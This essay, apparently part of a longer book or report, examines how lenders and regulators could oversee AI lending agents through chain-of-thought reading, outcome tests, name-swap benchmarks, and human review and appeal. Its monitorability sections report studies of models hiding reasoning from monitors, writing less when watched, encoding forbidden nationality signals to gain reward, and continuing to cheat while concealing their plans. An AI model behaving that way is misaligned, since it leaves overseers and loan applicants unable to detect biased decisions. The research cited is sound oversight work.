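Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. Lender B's agent writes one at each step of its search, and an examiner could read it for signs that the fundraising page influenced its recommendation. Because the agent writes this text before making the recommendation, it looks more trustworthy than a letter written afterwards.

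A system's stated reasons can still mislead. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats whether written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning as a separate question from whether a person can follow it and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) showed that a loan decision can depend on something the written reasoning omits, even when that reasoning reads like an ordinary review of the applicant's finances. They tested whether this is possible, so their result does not estimate how often it happens in practice.

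A model's written working can be expected to be informative mainly because the model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word. To solve a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results, where people can see them. That limit is rising quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that oversight relies on are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

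Deciding on a $15,000 loan takes much less reasoning than solving a 40-minute competition problem. A model can probably weigh a court judgment, a news story and a fundraising page without writing anything down, and older models may have been able to as well. The model's written reasoning therefore probably reveals less about a short lending decision than about a long engineering task.

Models are also getting better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' difficulty doing this as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, although they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models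 leave out content in ordinary use.

Lender B might give its agent such an instruction with good intentions, telling it never to discuss an applicant's family or health. A model that complies will stop mentioning the fundraising page, but the page may affect its recommendation as much as before. The lender would have removed the evidence of the problem and could easily believe the problem was solved. Announcing an audit could also backfire. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

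OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces these changes to how companies build models. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text that other models wrote can both give a model more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through what they write. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

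In an invented example, Lender B has refused 1,000 people after its agent read a page about a relative's illness, and the page affected 200 of those decisions. The agent's working lists the page as a factor in 160 of those 200 cases and in none of the other 800. In the 840 cases where the working does not list the page, it still affected 40 decisions, or about 5%. The lender then switches to a newer model whose working lists the page in only 80 of the 200 affected cases. Now the working does not list the page in 920 cases, and the page affected 120 of them, or 13%. An examiner would see fewer worrying files after the switch, although the agent was misusing the page just as often.

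### Reasons as evidence

Despite these limits, a system's written reasoning still has some value. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading it as an imperfect but promising safeguard to use alongside others. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning caught more misbehavior than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was typically more informative. That study predates the newest models, but AISI still considers monitoring the reasoning useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

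The agent's written working is much more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. If the agent writes that a relative's illness will strain the applicant's finances, the lender has a strong reason to investigate, and a court would want to see that sentence. If the working mentions only income and debts, the lender learns much less. Lender B should therefore save the working with the rest of the file, but should not offer it as proof that the agent ignored the page.

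The decline may also be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its working is informative about its answer. It improved monitoring of all three models they tested, whose working had become less revealing for different reasons. A lender that buys its model from a supplier cannot add this training itself, and may not know whether the supplier has. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold before anyone can rely on reading a model's working, with an indicator for each that developers could publish. Lender B could ask for those indicators before it signs a contract, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

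Some would answer that people's stated reasons are unreliable too. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of confidential mortgage data from 2018 to 2021, in which lenders were more likely to give "Other" as the reason for refusing applicants of color than for refusing comparable white applicants. The finding suggests that lenders gave vague reasons unevenly before language models wrote any of them, though it doesn't prove that any particular reason was false. A lender that replaces its loan officers with an agent may be replacing one unreliable source of reasons with another.

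The reply works less well for a lender that replaces a scorecard. Lender A never had to trust anyone's account of why it refused the applicant, because the reasons came from the scorecard's points. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that we should not give up scrutiny of AI in exchange for more capable AI, and a lender that moves from a scorecard to an agent's own explanations is making that exchange.

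A lender can replay an agent's decisions and test its reasons on a large scale, which it can't do with a loan officer. Lender B could follow the design that Agarwal and colleagues used by taking 200 saved files, adding a fundraising page for a sick relative to a copy of each, and having the agent decide both versions. Suppose the agent refuses 60 of the originals and 84 of the copies, and only 3 of the 84 letters mention the relative or the page. Apart from chance variation between runs, the page caused at least 24 refusals, and at least 21 of the letters for those refusals left it out. Lender B would then have good grounds to stop sending letters written by that agent, however convincing they were.

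## Testing outcomes as a substitute

Lender B could judge its agent's decisions without reading any of its letters. Outcome testing judges a system by its decisions across many people instead of by its inputs or reasoning. If a lender refuses one group more often than another with similar finances, an examiner can demand an explanation, even if nobody knows what information the lender's system used.

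### Running a lender's rule on a test population

Gillis, who argues that inspecting inputs no longer works, proposes a test in three stages. The lender chooses its inputs and algorithm. A regulator then applies the finished rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers and records what each would pay. Finally, the regulator decides whether the price differences between groups amount to discrimination, using criteria that don't refer to the inputs. A similar test works for approvals and refusals.

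An automated lender has its pricing rule before anyone applies, so a regulator can test the rule in advance. When loan officers set the terms, the regulator had to wait until borrowers had received their prices. Gillis adds that the regulator could keep the test population secret from the lender, which would make it harder to tune a model to the test.

The regulator can also compare a new model with the practice it replaces, as the CFPB did in its published comparison of Upstart's model with a traditional one. When the bureau renewed its arrangement with Upstart in 2020, it required the company to report how accurate its predictions were for each group and how its model compared with others in giving people access to credit. A new model can pass this kind of comparison without eliminating gaps that older lending also produced. But keeping today's practice as the baseline forever would set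 a low standard, so Gillis suggests raising the baseline over time.

### Deciding who counts as similar

A raw gap in approval rates between groups rarely shows whether a lender discriminated, because the groups may differ in ways that the lender may legitimately consider. In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 68% of the first and 56% of the second. More people in the second group have recent late payments, and more of those late payers also use most of their available credit.

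| Applicants count as similar if they have | Gap in approval rates that remains |
|---|---|
| Applied to the same lender | 12 percentage points |
| The same late-payment record | 6 percentage points |
| The same late-payment record and level of credit use | 0 percentage points |

All three rows describe the same decisions. Whether the lender discriminated depends on whether heavy credit use is a fair reason to treat people differently. Gillis considers this a question of values, which data cannot settle. If the regulator accepted every fact that predicts default as a fair reason, no model could fail the test.

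Gillis argues that the list of facts limits only the comparison, so a lender could still use other inputs, such as rent payments, if they did not open a significant gap between otherwise similar people. This is an advantage when an agent makes the decision, because the regulator would not have to foresee everything the agent might read. But people would still have to agree on a short list of facts, and the list could hide a problem. If credit bureaus more often lacked the credit limits of people in the second group, those people's credit use would look too high, and the error would count as a legitimate difference in the last row of the table.

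### An audit based on profits

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that does not require such a list. If a lender prices every loan according to its risk, loans to each group should be about equally profitable. Higher profits from one group suggest that the lender overcharges that group for its risk.

The researchers examined 79,251 personal loans that an online lender made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to women earned 9.1%, and those to men 8.3%. The lender had apparently charged Black borrowers too little for their risk and women too much.

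The lender withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same inputs. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and overestimated women's. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but a lender could not legally use such a model. Using it would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by about three percentage points. Examiners might therefore criticize the change if they looked only at approval rates, but they would welcome it if they looked at profits.

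Comparing default rates would have been simpler but misleading. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and approves everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most approved borrowers in one group have a 9% risk and most in another have a 3% risk, the first group will default more often, even though the lender held both to the same standard.

The profit test also has a serious gap, because it covers only people who got loans. As Coots and colleagues point out, a lender could refuse minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly, and still pass. The applicant to lenders A and B did not get a loan, so the test does not cover their case.

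### Testing an agent

None of these tests requires a list of inputs, so a regulator could in principle use them on lender B's agent. The profit test needs only each borrower's group and payments, though outside mortgage lending the group is usually still a guess.

Hypothetical borrowers are also a problem when testing an agent that searches the web. If a regulator invented 2,000 applicants, lender B's agent would find either nothing about them or information about other people with the same names. The regulator could build a simulated web, but the agent might behave differently on the real one. The regulator could instead use the lender's past decisions, but then it could not test the agent before launch.

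Test results also apply to later decisions only while the system stays the same. Lender A's scorecard will treat next month's applicants as it treated the test population. Lender B's agent can decide the same file differently on two runs, and the supplier can replace the model. Lender B would therefore have to run each test case several times and repeat the test after every change.

### Changing only the name

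In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) adapted an older method for detecting discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching résumés under different names. They wrote synthetic profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage and gave each profile six names in turn, each suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model received one version at a time, so its input did not reveal that its answers were being compared.

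The model decided whether to approve each loan application and picked one of five interest-rate tiers for it. It decided whether to advance each job candidate and scored them from 0 to 100. It also decided whether to escalate each patient's case and rated its urgency from 1 to 5.

The researchers used five sets of instructions. Under four of them, the model had to decide directly, reason step by step before deciding, act out a debate between an advocate and a skeptic, or decide after being offered the chance to request one more piece of information. The fifth was a control that made the prompt longer without asking for reasoning.

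The information request comes closest to what lender B's agent does, but no tool ran. The model chose whether to request more information, then made its decision without receiving any. Every condition used a single model call, so the benchmark does not test an agent that searches.

The four models were Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Together they made 7,909 decisions. Haiku and Llama made decisions about hiring, lending and triage, while the reported results for Sonnet and Fable cover only hiring. Each hiring result is based on 24 profiles and each lending or triage result on 12, with every version run two or three times.

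### How six groups make noise look like bias

A model may score the same profile differently on two runs, so the researchers needed to know how much variation to expect if names had no effect. In an earlier draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores by the average difference between two identical runs. They took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity.

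The comparison was unfair because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. Let F(x) be the probability that one score is at most x. For k scores, the average spread is

∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

The expression in brackets is the probability that x falls between the lowest and highest scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the average spread is 1.128 standard deviations for two scores and 2.534 for six. Six scores therefore spread about 2.25 times as widely as two on average, even if names have no effect on the model's scores. For example, if scores for the same job candidate have a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs will differ by about 4.5 points on average, and six runs will spread over about 10.1.

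The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. In the earlier replay example, lender B's second system refused the same applicant in 17 of 20 runs. If its true refusal rate is 85%, two runs will disagree 25.5% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), and six runs will not all agree 62% of the time (1 − 0.85⁶ − 0.15⁶). An examiner who tried six names on that file would probably see the decision change at least once and might wrongly blame the names.

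The researchers fixed the error by comparing the spread across the six groups with the spread they would expect from six runs of the same profile. They also shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the gap between group averages was as large as the real one. This second test can detect a small effect that consistently favors the same group, even if the overall spread looks normal.

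### Small and mixed results

Morla and colleagues report results for 34 combinations of model, subject and instructions. In the 23 where they considered the noise estimate usable, the median spread was 0.88 times what noise alone would produce. The spread clearly exceeded the noise in only two combinations, both with Llama and one in lending. The same groups did not consistently score higher or lower in either combination, and the researchers advise readers to discount both because the noise estimates for them were unstable.

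The shuffling test found a consistent pattern in four other combinations, all in hiring, of which two involved Sonnet, one Fable and one Llama. In all four, white men's names scored lowest, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. Karvonen and Marks found a bias in the same direction when they gave models realistic hiring instructions. But in one combination that narrowly missed statistical significance, Black men's names scored lowest, and the gap of 4.54 points was the largest in the study.

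One of the four patterns was also clear in the decisions. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50.0% of candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The ratio is 0.77, below the 0.80 that US employment regulators use as a warning sign. The researchers caution that this was one result out of 34 and came from only 24 invented profiles.

Neither lending nor triage showed a consistent pattern. The lending result for Haiku is weak evidence because Haiku approved 93.8% of the borderline applications, which left little room for names to matter. Llama approved 56.0% of them and still showed no consistent pattern. With 12 profiles and three runs of each version, the test would detect a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise about 92% of the time, but a shift of 0.5 only 48%. A lender could fairly take these results as evidence against a large bias but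 not a moderate one.

The researchers expected more elaborate instructions to amplify bias, but found no such trend. Requests for more information did not differ reliably by group either. In hiring, 16.7% of Haiku's responses contained such a request when the case used a Black woman's name, compared with 8.3% to 13.3% for other names, a difference well within what chance would produce.

A full run with Haiku cost about $2.20, so lender B could easily afford to repeat such a test whenever its supplier changed the model, but it would have to interpret the results differently. This benchmark keeps the rest of the profile the same when the name changes, whereas an agent that can search would also find different court records, news stories and namesakes for a new name. A gap between names could then come from the model's reaction to the name or from what the search found. Lender B would want to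 know about both, but would need to save the pages the agent found to tell them apart.

### The end of the effects test

Until July 2026, Regulation B's effects test let borrowers challenge unequal results that a lender could not justify. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that ended the test, states that the Act does not provide for one.

The bureau argued mainly from the wording of the statutes. The Supreme Court has allowed claims about unequal effects under employment and housing laws that contain phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable," but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional committee reports, and the bureau decided that these could not make up for the missing language. The bureau also worried that lenders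 might consider protected characteristics to avoid being sued.

Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Some opponents noted that the Supreme Court had allowed such claims under a housing provision with no phrase about effects. The bureau replied that closely connected provisions had indicated that the housing law allowed them, and that the credit statute has no similar provisions. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows such claims, so a court could still disagree with the bureau. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reported that state attorneys general and consumer groups were likely to sue.

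The new commentary still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. Outcome statistics could help prove that intention. But the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), notes that the bureau had already told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

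That kind of evidence may not exist for an agent. Suppose lender B's agent treats fundraising pages for medical bills as a bad sign and therefore refuses more applicants from one ethnic group. Nobody at the lender chose the pages or knew that the agent used them. An outcome test might be the only way to discover the pattern, but the pattern alone would no longer violate the regulation.

Mortgage lenders can still face claims about unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws are unchanged, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). It predicts that the new rule will matter most for loans that Act does not cover, including credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans like the one our applicant wanted. American Banker names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that still have strict rules. Whether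 an unequal pattern is unlawful for loans like the applicant's may therefore depend on the state.

Many lenders will probably keep testing because of these laws. Some industry commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' demographics for testing. But outsiders may never see the results, because Regulation B lets a lender withhold the results of a qualifying self-test from regulators and from applicants who sue, provided the lender corrects any likely violation. This encourages lenders to look for problems, but testing in private doesn't make them accountable to anyone.

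According to Morla and colleagues, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a yearly bias audit, with the results published by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit compares only who was selected, so it could cover a tool that chooses its own inputs.

### Supervising the process or the result

AI developers have a similar disagreement about whether people or other models should check the steps a system takes during training (process-based supervision) or reward it for the final result (outcome-based supervision). A list of approved inputs resembles process-based supervision, and Gillis's test resembles outcome-based supervision.

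In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for the research organization Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for building AI systems out of steps that people can understand and check. Some tasks, such as long-range forecasts, don't produce results soon enough to reward. They also warned that a very capable system rewarded for results could find harmful ways to score well. Results can also be missing in lending, where a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.

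Early experiments gave this view some support. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues found that models trained with feedback on each step got about as many answers right as models trained with feedback only on final answers. But the models trained only on answers more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained one model to judge individual steps and another to judge final answers, then used each to choose among many solutions to harder problems. The model that judged steps chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the model that judged final answers.

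Rewarding results later proved very effective. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a model that learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers and improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding intermediate steps, but found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was right. The best argument for supervising capable systems by their outcomes is that they may find good methods their supervisors would not have thought of or could not evaluate. Gillis makes a similar point about credit models that find useful information outside the traditional inputs.

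But a system can also reach a rewarded result by a forbidden method. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had a language model summarize loan applications and then decide them from its summaries. The rewards favored decisions that depended on applicants' nationality. Ordinary training on the final results taught the model to hint at nationality in its summaries, while training that rewarded each step according to an overseer's approval avoided this.

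Process supervision can also fail if it covers only what a model writes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat. The model learned to hide the plans and often kept cheating. Lender B would do better to control which sources its agent can open than to reward it for writing acceptable reasons.

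Unlike a training reward, a regulator's test measures the system without changing it. But if a lender knows the test in advance and keeps adjusting its agent until it passes, the test shapes the agent much as a reward would. The agent might then treat the test cases equally but still treat real applicants as it did before. Gillis's secret test population would help prevent this, and Morla and colleagues likewise keep some of their profiles private.

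### What a refused applicant learns

Suppose a regulator decides that only late payments count as a legitimate difference in the invented example. Six percentage points of the gap then remain, so the lender refused about 60 more people in the second group than if it had treated them like similar people in the first. The regulator could demand an explanation and make the lender change its system. But the lender refused 440 people in that group, and the test cannot show which 60 of them it would otherwise have approved.

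A lender can also pass such a test while making serious mistakes about individuals. If lender B's agent attributed strangers' court judgments to 3% of applicants in every group, a comparison of groups would show no gap. The applicant with the $3,100 judgment would still not know that it was the reason for the refusal, or that it might be someone else's.

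## Human review, appeal and liability as a substitute

If the $3,100 judgment wasn't the applicant's, the loan officer at lender B could have prevented the mix-up by asking about it. Many rules on automated decisions rely on someone asking such questions. If nobody does, the applicant might still demand an explanation and appeal, or a court might hold the lender liable for its mistake. In theory, none of these remedies requires a list of inputs.

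### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green first objects that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and often make the decision worse when they override it.

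The second objection is that if reviewers are ineffective, requiring them makes a flawed algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt it and avoid responsibility for the harm. At lender B, an examiner who sees an officer's name on every refusal could ask fewer questions about the agent.

Green would instead make an agency justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its staff can oversee it, and submit both to public review. A private lender has no comparable public process, but a bank supervisor could ask for the same evidence.

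### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone," the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, according to a summary by EPIC, an organization for ethnographers in industry.

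One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, partly because the autopilot normally flew the plane there. Public accounts nevertheless focused on the pilots' errors.

Lender B's officer is in a similar position. The officer saw only the agent's summary and so cannot explain the decision. If the applicant sues, the lender and the agent's supplier can both still point out that a person accepted the recommendation. The lender might then discipline the officer and keep using the agent unchanged.

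### Experiments with reviewers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). They made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system designed to be fair and others with advice from one that discriminated.

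Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, according to the center's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Advice from the fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. An earlier summary (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. Both can be true, since people may rarely follow advice and still fail to tell good advice from bad, in which case their review adds independence but does not filter out discrimination.

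Reviewers can also adopt the system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they worked alone or with an unbiased AI. When the AI favored one race, they also favored that race, up to 90% of the time. The AI influenced some participants even when they thought its advice was poor.

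Other results are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. But its writers ran an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm, even after using it repeatedly and reading an explanation of how it worked.

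The difference may come partly from how good the reviewer is compared with the system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. As agents improve, a reviewer who second-guesses ordinary cases is therefore more likely to add mistakes than to remove them.

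Most of these experiments gave reviewers the facts of each case, and none had people review an agent that had searched the web and read far more than they had. Few studies measure how fair the combined human-AI decisions are, and Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that direct comparisons of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring remain scarce.

### What a reviewer can check

An officer at lender A can compare six entries with the applicant's documents in a few minutes. Lender B's agent may read 30 pages and give the officer a half-page summary. In a hypothetical example, the agent recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, and 50 of those recommendations are wrong because the agent confused the applicant with someone of the same name. The officer reads the summaries and overturns 40 refusals.

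A summary based on a false match reads much like one based on a true match, since both report an unpaid judgment. The officer is therefore no more likely to reverse a mistaken case than any other, and the 40 reversals correct about 2 of the 50 mistakes. The lender's statistics would still show that the officer disagreed with the agent 4% of the time, which could look like healthy oversight.

Reading all 1,000 files in full would take too long. At two minutes a page, a 30-page file takes an hour, so one person would need about half a working year. The lender would do better to give the officer a narrow question, such as whether anything besides the name connects a judgment to the applicant. If answering it takes three minutes a file and reveals 80% of the false matches, the officer catches 40 of the 50. But someone has to think of the question first, and it won't help with other kinds of mistakes.

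HIIG, a German research institute, studied credit lending and considers human judgment indispensable in ambiguous cases. Here the officer could phone the applicant and ask about the court judgment, which would be more useful than rereading the agent's sources. The applicant knows whether they have been to court and can offer proof of address, which the agent could not find in two searches.

Lenders can measure how often their reviewers notice mistakes. The piece in The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight. Airports already test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Lender B could add 40 files with a planted false match to its officers' work. If they caught 12, the detection rate would be 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 44%. The OCC's framework lets a bank adjust human oversight to the risk,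 and the detection rate would show an examiner how effective that oversight was.

### When a decision counts as automated

EU law gives people rights against automated decisions that US credit law does not. If lender B made the same decision in the EU, the main rule would be Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 25, 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

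Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Lender B would probably respond that Article 22 does not apply because its officer makes the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice weakened that response in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA gave the applicant the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

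The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the person might be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the bank would not know how the bureau produced the score and the bureau would say it had not made a decision.

If lender B rented its agent from a supplier and usually followed the agent's recommendations, the supplier might therefore be making the Article 22 decisions. The case was about a numerical probability, and lender B's agent writes its recommendation in words, but the reasoning seems to apply to both. If lender B ran the agent itself, an officer's routine approval would probably not avoid Article 22 either. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change a decision and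 should consider all the relevant data, which an officer who reads only a summary doesn't do.

The rule can leave applicants with fewer rights when human review improves. If lender B gave its officers the time and evidence to review each case properly, its decisions would no longer be solely automated, and applicants would lose their Article 22 right to contest them, even though careful officers still make mistakes.

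### What the lender would have to explain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet had not adequately explained the assessment.

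On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the company must tell people which of their data it used and explain how it actually used that data. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The court suggested that a company might satisfy the rule by telling people how much the result would have changed with different data.

Lender B would have to reveal more under this ruling than in a US adverse action notice. It would have to tell the applicant that it used a court record, and also the fundraising page if the agent took that into account. The GDPR also lets people ask where a company got data about them, which would lead the applicant to the county court index.

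Explaining how the agent used each item would be harder. In the earlier replay example, removing the judgment cut refusals from 17 in 20 runs to 6 in 20. Lender B could tell the applicant this, which would come close to what the court suggested. If the lender objected that the fundraising page contained a relative's medical details, or that part of the method was a trade secret, it would have to show the material to a regulator or court, which would decide what to disclose.

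Some researchers doubt that such explanations achieve much. SmarterArticles describes a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction," and three German researchers who show that the most popular explanation methods cannot tell people whether a decision was wrong. For example, if a model's output for an applicant depends on a stranger's debt, a Shapley calculation will correctly give that debt a large share, but it won't show that the debt is someone else's. Applicants often know whether a debt is theirs, though, so they can find the error themselves if the explanation identifies the debt precisely enough.

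### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight in Article 14 and a right to an explanation in Article 86. The table shows what these articles and the GDPR would require of lender B.

| Provision | What it would require for lender B's agent | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation of which personal data went into an automated decision, and how | May 25, 2018 |
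| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a way to contest a solely automated decision, if the lender relies on contract or consent | May 25, 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets a person interpret, override and stop the agent | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026, though lenders could dispute this |

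Article 14 covers the same high-risk systems as the Act's logging rules. Under the Commission's online text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign competent, trained people with the authority to intervene.

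These rules let the officer reject a recommendation but may not give them a reason to. As with logging, the Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require that check when a lender matches an applicant to a court record.

Article 14 was due to apply to credit systems from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, moved the date to December 2, 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of October 2026, only one harmonized standard, on quality management, had been published, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

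Systems already in service on the new date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a lender could keep an unchanged scorecard outside the rules for many years. Lender B would find that harder, because its supplier may replace the language model every few months, and a regulator might well consider each replacement a significant change.

Article 86 covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR misses. It gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions that a company makes "on the basis of the output" of the system (RGPD, *Article 86*), so a real human review does not remove it.

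The starting date of Article 86 is open to argument. The July regulation postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, but AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX. Read literally, the right has therefore applied since August 2, 2026. A consumer manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the same date before the amendment. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until those rules take effect. The lender could also cite the exemption for existing systems, whose wording covers the whole Act.

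AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the right to an explanation in the GDPR. For loans, a 2023 directive on consumer credit, which EU countries had to apply from November 20, 2026, may matter more. It lets consumers request an explanation, human intervention and a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. The EU evidently did not consider a right of appeal enough, because the directive also bars lenders from using sensitive data, such as health information, and from treating social networks as a source.

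### Whether people appeal

Health insurance suggests that people rarely use such a right. The research organization KFF found that people insured through the federal US marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers denied in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that people appealed. The people who appealed probably had better cases than average, but many others with good cases may not have appealed.

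The applicant has a good chance on appeal if the refusal letter mentions the court judgment. They can then supply their date of birth and previous addresses for an officer to compare with the court file. The officer would need access to the evidence and permission to disregard the judgment. If the lender only reran the agent, the agent could easily find the same namesake and refuse again.

An appeal is much less likely to correct an influence that the letter omits. The applicant doesn't know that the agent saw the fundraising page, so they have no reason to explain that they aren't responsible for a relative's medical bills. Without a list of inputs, the usefulness of a right of appeal depends heavily on how complete the explanation is.

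### Making the lender pay

Liability might seem to avoid the need for explanations. A lender that has to pay for its mistakes has a reason to prevent them, whether or not anyone else understands its system. For example, US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, so most of the cost of fraud falls on other parties, mainly banks and merchants. Banks have invested heavily in detecting fraud, and cardholders never needed to know which inputs the detection systems used.

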